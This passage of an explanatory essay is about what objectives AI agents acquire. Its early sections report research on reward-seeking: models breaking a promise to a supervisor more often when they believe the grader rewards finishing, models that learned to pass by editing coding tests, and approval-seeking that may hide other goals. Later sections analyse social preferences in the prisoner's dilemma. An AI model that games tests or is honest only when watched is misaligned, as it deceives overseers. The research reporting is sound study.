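| A habit of cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| To want the highest combined score | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| To want whatever the grader rewards | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

All three earn the same reward in training, so which one the designer gets will depend on other things, such as which is easiest to learn.

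Real systems have gone wrong in this way. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Nobody can yet predict such results reliably. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They describe unintended goal-directed behaviour outside training as common. They did the study because the field had no principled account of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments.

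Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a system trained by reward does not necessarily want reward, though reward influences what the system becomes. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, takes up one of his examples, a machine that gets a reward for each piece of trash it picks up. Whenever its trash detector fires and it reaches out, a reward follows, and training strengthens the link between the detector and the arm. The link doesn't require any representation of reward, and a machine that runs on such links will keep grabbing trash when there is no reward.

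Training also strengthens any behavior that happens to accompany success. Suppose a designer rewards a negotiating system for reaching agreements. Half of its opening messages flatter the other party, and these lead to a deal three times in four, while the plain ones do so once in four. If training makes each kind of message more common in proportion to its success, after one round flattery makes up 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.125) = 75% of the messages, though the designer never rewarded flattery itself.

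Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. For flattery this is 0.125 / 0.5, or 25 percentage points, as above. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the policy was just a table of probabilities for 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the experimenters added a trait that was correlated with quality but absent from the reward function. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

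*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that measures the separate pressures making a trait more or less common during training, and checks it across several training set-ups and models. Arguments about whether training will make models deceptive or power-seeking have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to make them testable. A developer who knew which pressure was making an unwanted trait more common could remove that pressure instead of training against the trait itself.

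Wanting reward could be one of the traits that spread. Working out what the grader checks and then supplying it helps with almost any task, whereas a habit of grabbing trash helps only where there is trash. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, explores this with a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to win out over task-specific habits. Enough variety can make up for such reasoning being very rare at the start. One reader commented that generality can't be what distinguishes reward-seeking from ordinary skill, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments. If that is right, varied training should spread useful general skills as well.

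### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens in real language models. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and measures it by changing those beliefs, much as in the last column of the table above.

They did so with invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader favours double quotation marks in computer code and users favour single ones. In another set the preferences are the other way round. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then had both copies write code. If 80% of the first copy's programs used double quotes and 30% of the second's did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users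 would have a negative gap. (The study mostly reports gaps in log-odds, which allow fairer comparisons when a habit is already very common or very rare.)

The grader and the users must have opposing preferences. When the researchers tried documents about only one party's preferences, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users would have looked like a reward-seeker. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might realise it was being tested and respond to that.

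They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests when users and the grader conflicted. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully overcome this.

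The main experiment used four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 versions of each snapshot and gave them 14 coding tests. The versions covered three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, later snapshots sided more with the grader. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they were not just more responsive to the documents in general.

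A similar experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other set reversed this. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
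|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before it had seen any documents. It largely stopped doing so when it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty. Sen's committed player keeps her promise even though she would gain by breaking it, whereas the late snapshot could look just as trustworthy to a supervisor only while it believed that honesty scored well. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

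Models that have learned to cheat seem especially sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had rewarded for passing coding tests and that had learned to pass by editing the tests. On one coding-style question, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

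The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of a single family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports a course project that tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. That counts against treating the o3 result as a general law, but it may also reflect the set-up. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

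The method also doesn't show why a model tries to please its grader. Approval might be the model's final goal, or the model might have another goal and seek approval to avoid being modified, which would be an instance of the goal protection that Omohundro predicted. Both kinds of model behave well while they believe a grader is watching. If the grader disappears, the first has no approval left to seek, and the second no longer has a reason to hide its other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a system might instead pursue other things closely tied to its success in training, and that reward is not an especially likely target among them.

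Training that rewards good conduct directly has had more encouraging results. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and report improvements on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended to areas outside the training and held up when testers tried to undermine them, as a designer would hope if the model had acquired the traits themselves. But benchmarks have graders too, so a capable reward-seeker could also do well on them. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

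## Caring about other agents' payoffs

Even if training always produced the objective that a designer wrote down, the designer would still have to decide what to write. One option is to make an agent's utility depend on everyone's points, not only its own. Economists have proposed several formulas for this, mostly to explain how people behave in laboratory games. These formulas lead to quite different behavior in the prisoner's dilemma.

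### Altruism and spite

The simplest formula adds some multiple of the other player's points to one's own:

*U* = own points + *a* × other player's points

An agent is altruistic if *a* is positive and spiteful if it is negative. If *a* = 1, the agent counts both players' points equally and wants the highest combined score.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An altruist's utility is its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's. If its partner cooperates, the altruist gets a utility of 3 + 3*a* from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it does best to cooperate once *a* reaches 2/3. If its partner defects, it gets 5*a* from cooperating and 1 + *a* from defecting, so it does best to cooperate once *a* reaches 1/4.

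Defection is therefore dominant below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant above 2/3. Between these values the altruist defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors, because cooperating with a defector sacrifices less and helps more. The altruist gives up 1 point to give a defector 4, but would have to give up 2 points to give a cooperator 3.

Two such agents are playing the game of Chicken. If each settles on a single move, the only equilibria are the two in which one defects and the other cooperates. If *a* = 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 2/3, but then both defect one time in nine.

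These thresholds depend on the points. In the earlier notation, an altruist cooperates with a cooperator if *a* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), and with a defector if *a* is at least (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*). If the points were 4, 3, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds would be 1/3 and 1. An agent with *a* = 1/2 would then cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, which is the opposite of what it does in the original game, even though both games are prisoner's dilemmas.

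Spite makes defection more attractive. With *a* = −1/2, defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's utility by 3.5, compared with 2 for a selfish agent. At *a* = −1, the agent cares only about the size of its lead. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then equally good, since neither player is ahead. The players therefore have nothing to gain by making a deal.

### Caring about the other agent's utility

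A designer might prefer an agent to care about how well its partner's preferences are satisfied. But if the partner is altruistic too, its utility depends on the agent's, which depends on the partner's, and so on. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such interdependent utilities determine each agent's preferences over who gets what.

For two players the answer is simple. Let A get *x* points and B get *y*, and let each add *a* times the other's utility to its own points:

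*U*(A) = *x* + *a* × *U*(B)
*U*(B) = *y* + *a* × *U*(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *U*(A) = (*x* + *ay*)/(1 − *a*²). If *a* is between 0 and 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so A ranks outcomes exactly as it would if it put weight *a* on B's points, and all the thresholds above still apply. For example, if *a* = 1/2 and both cooperate, each has a utility of 6 instead of 4.5, but the utility of every other outcome is also multiplied by 4/3.

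If *a* is 1 or more, any increase in one player's pleasure raises the other's by at least as much, so the feedback never dies down and the equations no longer describe anything sensible.

Larger groups amplify these weights more. Suppose each of ten agents adds 0.1 times the utility of every other agent to its own points. Each agent then cares about the other nine directly, and also indirectly, because the agents it cares about care about them. Solving the ten equations shows that each agent ranks outcomes as if it put a weight of 0.5 on every other agent's points, five times the weight the designer chose. If she raised the weight from 0.1 to 1/9, the feedback would be unlimited.

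### Inequity aversion

Altruists always want others to have more. Real people sometimes pay to reduce what someone else gets, as Weibull's responders do when they refuse a small share. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that allows for both kinds of behaviour. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, call it the most cited and influential model of its kind. For two players it is:

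*U* = own points − *α* × (points behind the other player) − *β* × (points ahead of the other player)

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *α* is at least as large as *β*, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also kept *β* below 1, since anyone with a *β* above 1 would throw away money to reduce their lead.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation still has a utility of 3 and mutual defection a utility of 1, because neither player is ahead. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5*β*, which is no better than 3 once *β* reaches 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5*α*, which is always worse than 1. An agent is therefore a conditional cooperator once *β* reaches 0.4. If both players are conditional cooperators, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, however strongly they dislike inequality.

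An inequity-averse agent that is ahead behaves like an altruist with *a* = *β*/(1 − *β*), which is 2/3 when *β* = 0.4. So the two thresholds for cooperating with a cooperator are equivalent. The two kinds of agent differ only when behind, when the altruist is still willing to give but the inequity-averse agent would like the other player to have less.

The fear of falling behind can also prevent cooperation between two agents who would both prefer it. Suppose *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, and one agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Its expected utility is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) if it cooperates and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it defects. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%.

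### Welfare preferences

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that people care about the total and about whoever has least. Their formula has two weights, here called *w* and *d*:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × own points + *w* × [*d* × lowest points + (1 − *d*) × total points]

The weight *w* measures how much the agent cares about the group, and *d* measures how much of that concern goes to the worst-off player. If *d* = 0, the formula reduces to altruism with *a* = *w*. If *d* = 1, the agent doesn't care about the total, and in our game it acts like an inequity-averse agent. It cooperates with cooperators once *w* reaches 0.4 and never cooperates with defectors, because it would then be the worst-off player, with nothing.

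In general, the agent cooperates with a cooperator if *w* is at least 2/(3 + 2*d*) and with a defector if *w* is at least 1/(4 − 4*d*). At *d* = 1/2 both thresholds are 1/2. When *w* is between the two thresholds, the agent plays Chicken if *d* is below 1/2 and is a conditional cooperator if *d* is above 1/2. The table gives one example of each objective.

| Objective | Both cooperate | It cooperates alone | It defects alone | Both defect | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
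|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Spiteful, *a* = −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | Defect | Defect |
| Altruistic, *a* = 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Altruistic, *a* = 0.8 | 5.4 | 4 | 5 | 1.8 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Inequity-averse, *α* = 1, *β* = 0.6 | 3 | −5 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Welfare, *w* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

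The table contains all four possible patterns of best replies, and three of them belong to agents that care about others in a benevolent or at least fair-minded way. A designer who wants an agent to care about others therefore also has to specify what it should do when it is behind, and this choice involves a trade-off. Against a selfish partner, the altruist with *a* = 0.8 cooperates and gets 0 points while the partner gets 5. The inequity-averse agent and its partner get 1 point each. The altruist secures the higher total by letting itself be exploited.

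### Estimates from experiments

In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review the experimental literature and conclude that a large majority of people have some preference of this sort. They take their average values from a later version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, which combines 297 estimates from 41 articles. The mean is 0.533 for *α* and 0.326 for *β*.

Someone with exactly these preferences would give up $1 when behind if doing so took at least $2.88 from the richer person. When ahead, she would give up $1 if the poorer person got at least $2.07.

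In our prisoner's dilemma, she would defect. Her utility from defecting on a cooperator is 5 − 5 × 0.326 = 3.37, slightly more than the 3 she would get from cooperating. A machine given average human values would also defect here, though it would cooperate if the temptation were a little smaller.

The averages also vary with the type of experiment. In dictator experiments, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, the mean is 0.266 for *α* and 0.387 for *β*. In games where both players make choices, the means are 0.727 and 0.214, so people seem to mind being behind much more, and being ahead much less, than in dictator experiments. Fehr and Charness suggest that players in these games are more likely to see each other as opponents. Some may also be punishing an unkind intention, which a formula based only on payoffs cannot distinguish from a dislike of being behind.

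Nor do most people resemble the average. In the 2022 version of their paper, Nunnari and Pozzi report a median of only 0.12 for *α*, and around 40% of the estimates were zero or negative, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. One way to sort individuals is to have them choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one, varying the cost and who comes out ahead. Fehr and Charness collect the results of nine such surveys, with these ranges:

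| Type | Five student samples | Four general samples |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

The general public is clearly less selfish and more averse to inequality than students. Fehr and Charness add that altruism is more common among students, at 37% on average against 19% for the general public. This second finding is less certain, because nearly three-quarters of the people in the general samples come from two waves of a single German panel, in which only 12–13% were altruists. In the Danish sample the share was 47%, higher than in three of the five student samples.

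Experiments on students have nevertheless shaped the debate about which formula is right. In one of Charness and Rabin's experiments, 69% of students chose 400 for themselves and 750 for someone else over 400 each. In another, half chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each, giving up 25 so that the other person gained 350. An inequity-averse person would choose 400 each both times, because the alternative leaves her with less than the other person. Charness and Rabin concluded that a wish to reduce inequality doesn't explain why people destroy others' payoffs. But later studies found that economics students care less about equality, relative to the total payoff, than other people do, so this conclusion may not apply to the public.

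### What counts as a fair share

Inequity aversion also requires a standard of equity. Fehr and Schmidt used equality, which is reasonable when an experimenter hands money to strangers in a laboratory. It is less obviously reasonable when the players have produced the money themselves.

Fehr and Charness discuss an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues that distinguishes several standards of fairness. Players invested money, and chance determined whether each got a high or a low return. They were then paired, and each proposed how to divide the pair's total output. Suppose player 1 invests 20 at a return of 4 and player 2 invests 10 at a return of 2, so that they produce 80 and 20. The table shows how different people would divide the 100.

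| Standard | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the output | 50 | 50 |
| Equal incomes after subtracting the investments | 55 | 45 |
| Shares in proportion to investment | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Each keeps what they produced | 80 | 20 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of their participants wanted equal shares, 38.1% wanted shares in proportion to investment and 18.4% thought people should keep what they had produced. They did not test for the standard in the second row. In a later study with Norwegian and German students, the figures were 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%. People who all dislike unfairness can therefore disagree about which outcome is unfair, and any designer who writes a fairness term into an objective is choosing one standard of fairness over others.

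Some behaviour doesn't fit any formula about payoffs. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) argues that such formulas explain well why people give money away, reject low offers and cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. But it also describes an experiment by John List in which the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When List added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, only 20% took it, but the most common choice was now to give nothing. Giving $2.50 and giving nothing led to the same payoffs as before, so no fixed ranking of payoffs can explain the shift from one to the other. Like Sen's guest with the last apple, the dictators seem to have cared about what their choice meant, given the alternatives.

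### Fair-minded people in selfish company

Fair-minded people may act selfishly if they expect others to do so. To match the results of earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *β* was 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. Only the last group would ever cooperate in our prisoner's dilemma. Given Fehr and Schmidt's values of *α*, people in this group would have to be at least 86% sure that their partner would cooperate, and some would have to be 95% sure.

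Now suppose these people meet as strangers and know the proportions. A partner has at most a 40% chance of being a potential cooperator, so nobody cooperates. An observer would see a population of selfish people, although two-fifths of them would gladly have cooperated with one another. (Since many people do cooperate in one-shot experiments, they must either be more optimistic than this or have other motives.)

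Markets have a similar effect. Weibull's example, with one proposer and one responder, is a simple version of the ultimatum game, in which responders get about 40% of the money on average. But when several responders compete for the same offer, proposers offer far less and responders accept low offers much more often.

Fehr and Charness explain how this can happen even if every responder hates inequality. Suppose a proposer with $100 to split offers $3, and two responders can each accept or reject it. If only one accepts, she gets the $3 and the proposer keeps $97. If both accept, one of them, chosen at random, gets the $3. If both reject, nobody gets anything. Suppose also that both responders have *α* = 2 and *β* = 0.5. Each would reject any offer below $40 if she were the only responder.

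With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages the penalties over the other two people. If a responder expects her rival to accept, rejecting gives her a utility of −100, because she has nothing and the others have $100 between them. Accepting gives her an even chance of the $3 and an expected utility of −95.9. She can't stop the proposer from getting the $97, so she does better to try for the $3. If she expected her rival to reject, she would reject too, and her utility would be 0.

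Fehr and Charness cite experimental evidence that beliefs of this kind are a key reason responders give in under competition. Conversely, a selfish proposer facing a single responder who might reject an unfair offer has good reason to make a fair one.

### Rotten kids

A single altruist can sometimes make everyone cooperate. In Becker's rotten kid theorem, discussed above, a selfish child refrains from hurting a generous parent because the parent shares whatever the family has. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) gives the general proof. If the head of the family gives something to every child, and gives each of them more when there is more to share, then each child's final income rises with the family total. A child who wants only money will therefore act to maximize that total.

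Bergstrom concludes that the theorem fails once we make "slight concessions toward realism". Suppose again that a parent has $80 and a child has $20, and that the parent always equalises their money. The child could earn another $20 by working, but the effort would be as bad for him as losing $15. If he works, the family has $120 and he gets $60, which is worth $45 to him after subtracting the effort. If he stays idle, he gets $50. So he stays idle, although his working would make the two of them $5 better off in total.

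The parent could solve this by counting the child's effort as well as his money. She would then aim to leave both of them equally well off, at $52.50 each net of effort, and the child would work. Not every case can be solved this way. In an earlier paper, Bergstrom worked out the general condition that the children's preferences must meet for the theorem to hold. Roughly, a child's actions may affect everyone's well-being, but they must not make it cheaper for the parent to please him than to please his siblings. If they do, he can gain by reducing the family's income in a way that attracts more of the parent's money. The theorem also fails when people can choose when to spend, since a child may spend everything early and count on the parent to rescue him.

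The parent could also commit to a gift before the child chooses. If she gave him $27.50 and refused to adjust it later, he would keep everything he earned, so he would work. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, shows when each order of moves lets the altruist get the outcome she most wants. Moving first works if a small change in what a selfish agent does affects only his own payoff. Moving last works if the selfish agent can't manipulate the price of his own payoff. The child in this example does manipulate that price when he attracts extra money.

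### The Samaritan's dilemma

In a 1975 essay, the economist James Buchanan described a problem he called the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a recipient who expects help has less reason to help himself. In the following example, the recipient first decides whether to work, and the helper then decides whether to help. The helper's own payoff is listed first.

| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
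|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | −5, 28 | −15, 30 |
| **Helper doesn't help** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

An altruistic helper who puts weight *a* on the recipient's payoff will help a recipient who works if *a* is above 5/18 (about 0.28), and one who doesn't work if *a* is above 0.5. If *a* = 0.4, she therefore helps only if the recipient works, and he works because he foresees this. If *a* = 0.6, she helps regardless, so he stops working. The extra altruism raises his payoff from 28 to 30 but triples her loss from helping, so their combined payoff falls from 23 to 15.

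The more altruistic helper would like to threaten to withhold help, but she would not carry out the threat. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan meant the dilemma to be partly about this lack of "strategic courage".

Some economists dispute whether altruism is the problem. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* also finds that the dilemma appears when altruism passes a threshold, but argues that it is no dilemma because the result is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. That is true of the example too, but only because the recipient already has his favourite outcome. The helper with *a* = 0.6 has a utility of 3, and would have 11.8 if the recipient worked. Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, point out that Buchanan never said why the Samaritan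 helps. They argue that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma, and that the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back.

### Threats that altruists won't carry out

Altruists may have the same difficulty with partners they meet repeatedly. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists find agreements hard to enforce because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. But they are also less tempted to betray anyone, so altruism could help or hinder cooperation overall.

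In our prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players cooperate until someone defects and then both defect forever. This sustains cooperation only if they value the future enough that losing later cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting now, which requires a discount factor of at least (2 − 3*a*)/(4 − *a*). This minimum is 0.5 for selfish players and falls to 0.33 at *a* = 1/4, so a little altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain. But above 1/4, a player who faces a defector would prefer to cooperate, so the threat of permanent mutual defection is no longer credible. The players would need a different punishment, such as having the betrayer cooperate for a period while the victim defects.

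In other games, even slight altruism can make cooperation harder to sustain. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao 2008) lets each player choose how much to give, and players punish betrayal by going back to the amounts they would give anyway. In one example, giving an amount *g* raises the other player's payoff by *g* and lowers the giver's by *g*⁴, so the giver loses very little on small gifts. If both give the most efficient amount, each gains about 0.47 per round. After a betrayal, selfish players give nothing and get 0. Altruists with *a* = 1/4 still give enough that each gets 0.37, so a betrayer loses little in later rounds. They therefore need a discount factor of about 0.37 to sustain full cooperation, while selfish players need only 0.25. If the giver loses *g*² instead, small gifts are less efficient and altruism always helps.

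Povey (2010), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, adds that altruists may suffer less from punishment. If a court fines an altruist and gives the money to others, he takes some comfort in what they gain.

There is some evidence that altruistic people do punish less. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) cites an experiment in which American students could pay to punish people who contributed too little to a common fund. Students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, which is a small effect. Nakao cites studies of group lending in Thailand and nineteenth-century Ireland in which borrowers with close ties were more likely to default, but closeness may have mattered for reasons other than altruism.

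Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how much people gave away in a dictator game with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which moves sometimes went wrong. Those who gave more also cooperated more when the payoffs made it impossible for selfish players to sustain cooperation, but otherwise generosity made no detectable difference. An altruistic objective may therefore be most useful where repeated interaction and the threat of retaliation do not already give agents enough reason to cooperate.

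## Reciprocity, and whether a reward function can express it

The formulas for altruism and inequity aversion depend only on who ends up with what, but people often also care about how that outcome came about. Fehr and Charness give the example of two brothers sharing a pie. The first cuts it in two and lets the second choose. When the second takes the larger piece, the first complains that he would have taken the smaller one. The second answers that in that case his brother has got what he wanted. The first brother does have the piece he would have chosen, but he feels badly treated by his brother's choice.

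A preference for reciprocity is a preference for returning kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. To give a machine such a preference, a designer has to define kindness and then find a reward that tracks it.

### Homo reciprocans

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how evolution could favour helping an unrelated animal that is likely to return the help. He called this reciprocal altruism, although a selfish agent would do the same if it valued the future enough. In *Homo reciprocans, Homo egualis, and Other Contributors to the Human Behavioral Repertoire*, Gintis defines strong reciprocity as a tendency to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed and to punish those who break cooperative norms, even when doing so is to one's own disadvantage and a later benefit is implausible.

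Reciprocal altruists and strong reciprocators behave differently when they don't expect to meet someone again. Suppose a stranger helps a traveller who will never come back. If the traveller is only a reciprocal altruist, she has no reason to do anything in return, whereas a strong reciprocator will go out of her way to thank him. She would also make the effort to report him if he had cheated her.

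Homo reciprocans is an agent who starts out inclined to cooperate, keeps cooperating with those who do the same, and retaliates against those who don't. If he can punish others only by no longer cooperating, he does so, and cooperation can break down even in a group where most people started with good intentions.

Sceptics suspect that people in laboratories are just confused. In daily life they mostly deal with people they will meet again, so they may bring habits that make sense there into a game they play once. Gintis replies that people deal with strangers all the time and can tell a single encounter from a lasting relationship. Even if the sceptics are right about where the habit came from, preferences that began as a useful habit can be consistent.

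### Kindness in the prisoner's dilemma

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gave reciprocity a mathematical form. With an added weight *λ*, which measures how much the agent cares about reciprocity, the formula is:

*U* = own points + *λ* × partner's kindness × own kindness

Kindness can be positive or negative. The product of the two players' kindness is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so an agent gains by treating its partner as it believes the partner is treating it.

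We can measure a player's kindness by comparing what it gives the other player with the midpoint between the most and the least it could have given. Suppose A expects B to cooperate, and thinks B expects A to cooperate too. B could give A 3 points by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The midpoint is 1.5, so B's cooperation has a kindness of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A has the same choice, so A's kindness is 1.5 if it cooperates and −1.5 if it defects. A's utility is 3 + 2.25*λ* from cooperating and 5 − 2.25*λ* from defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when *λ* is at least 4/9, or about 0.44.

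If both players expect defection, B gives A only 1 point when B could have given 5. The midpoint is 3, so B's kindness is −2. A's utility is 1 + 4*λ* from defecting and −4*λ* from cooperating, so mutual defection is always an equilibrium, however much the players care about reciprocity. It is never an equilibrium for only one player to cooperate, because the exploited player would rather retaliate by defecting.

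An inequity-averse agent with *β* above 0.4 also cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors. The two agents differ if B has no choice, for example because B's defect button is broken. The inequity-averse agent still cooperates, because it doesn't want to get 5 points while B gets nothing. But B's kindness is zero, since B could not have given A anything else. As Rabin puts it, "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must." A reciprocator who cares only about points and reciprocity therefore defects.

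A machine that used this formula would sacrifice more readily as the stakes rose, which might surprise its designer. If we double all the points, the gain from defecting doubles but the product of the two kindness terms quadruples, so the weight needed for mutual cooperation falls from 4/9 to 2/9. Rabin assumed that people sacrifice less readily as the stakes rise. His version divides each kindness term by the range of what the player could have given, which makes the term independent of the stakes. The required weight then rises from 4 to 8 when the points double.

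The formula can also make feuds attractive. Mutual defection has a utility of 1 + 4*λ* and mutual cooperation a utility of 3 + 2.25*λ*. Once *λ* exceeds 8/7, both players prefer mutual defection because they get so much satisfaction from revenge. Rabin avoided this by adding a term that lowers a player's utility when others treat him badly. The term doesn't affect his best replies, since he can't change how others treat him, but it makes his utility in a feud lower than his points.

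### Moving in turn and judging character

Rabin's model covers two players who move at the same time. In 2004 Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger published a version for any number of players, who may move in turn. Fehr and Charness consider it an advantage that this version can explain why the second player in a prisoner's dilemma often cooperates if the first player did.

Suppose A moves first and expects B to copy its move. By cooperating, A gives B 3 points instead of 1. The midpoint is 2, so A's kindness is 1. B's utility is then 3 + 1.5*λ* from cooperating and 5 − 1.5*λ* from defecting, so B cooperates once *λ* reaches 2/3. B needs a higher weight than in the simultaneous game because it can now protect itself by defecting if A defects, so A's cooperation makes less difference to it. A might be completely selfish, since cooperating brings it 3 points and defecting brings it 1.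 Its move still counts as kind in the model, because kindness is measured by what A gave, regardless of motive.

In the economist David Levine's 1998 model, people care more about those who care about others. The weight a player puts on her partner's points is an average of her own altruism and what she believes her partner's to be. Suppose the two count equally and her own altruism is 0.8. With a partner like herself, her weight is 0.8, and she cooperates whatever the partner does. With a spiteful partner at −0.5, it is 0.15, and she always defects. With a selfish partner, whose altruism is 0, it is 0.4, and she cooperates if the partner defects, so the selfish partner can still exploit her. Levine's players don't need to know what a partner expected of them, but they have to infer the partner's character from behaviour.

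Gintis's chapter uses another measure, based on work by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, in which a partner is generous only if he leaves me with more than he gets. Mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff, so neither has anything to be grateful for, and it is not an equilibrium of our game however much they care about reciprocity. The measure works better in the ultimatum game, where a responder who gives reciprocity a weight of 1 rejects offers below about 29% of the money, which is close to what many real responders do. "Reciprocity" is therefore not yet a specification, because whether two reciprocators can cooperate at all depends on which reasonable definition of kindness is used.

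### Evidence that intentions matter

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether responders care about the offers a proposer could have made. In one version, the proposer could keep 8 and offer 2, or split the money 5/5. Responders rejected the 8/2 offer 44% of the time. In another version, both options were 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice, and responders rejected the offer only 18% of the time.

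No fixed function of the two payoffs can explain the difference. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, for example, gives the 8/2 split a utility of 2 − 6*α*, so a responder rejects it if *α* is above 1/3, whatever else the proposer could have offered. The reciprocity formula does explain a difference. If the proposer could have given 5 and expected the responder to accept 2, his kindness is −1.5. If she rejects, she loses 2 points and he loses 8, which is worth it to her if *λ* is above 1/6. If he had no choice, his kindness is 0 and she accepts. The formula therefore predicts that nobody would reject the forced offer, but 18% did. Some people seem to dislike the unequal split itself, while others seem to reject it only when the proposer chose it.

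Experimenters have also replaced the first player with a random device. In a study by Theo Offerman, the first move either helped or hurt the responder, who could then give up one unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by four. Fehr and Charness report how often responders repaid help with help and harm with harm:

| | First player chose | Random device chose |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 75% | 50% |
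| Harm | 83.3% | 16.7% |

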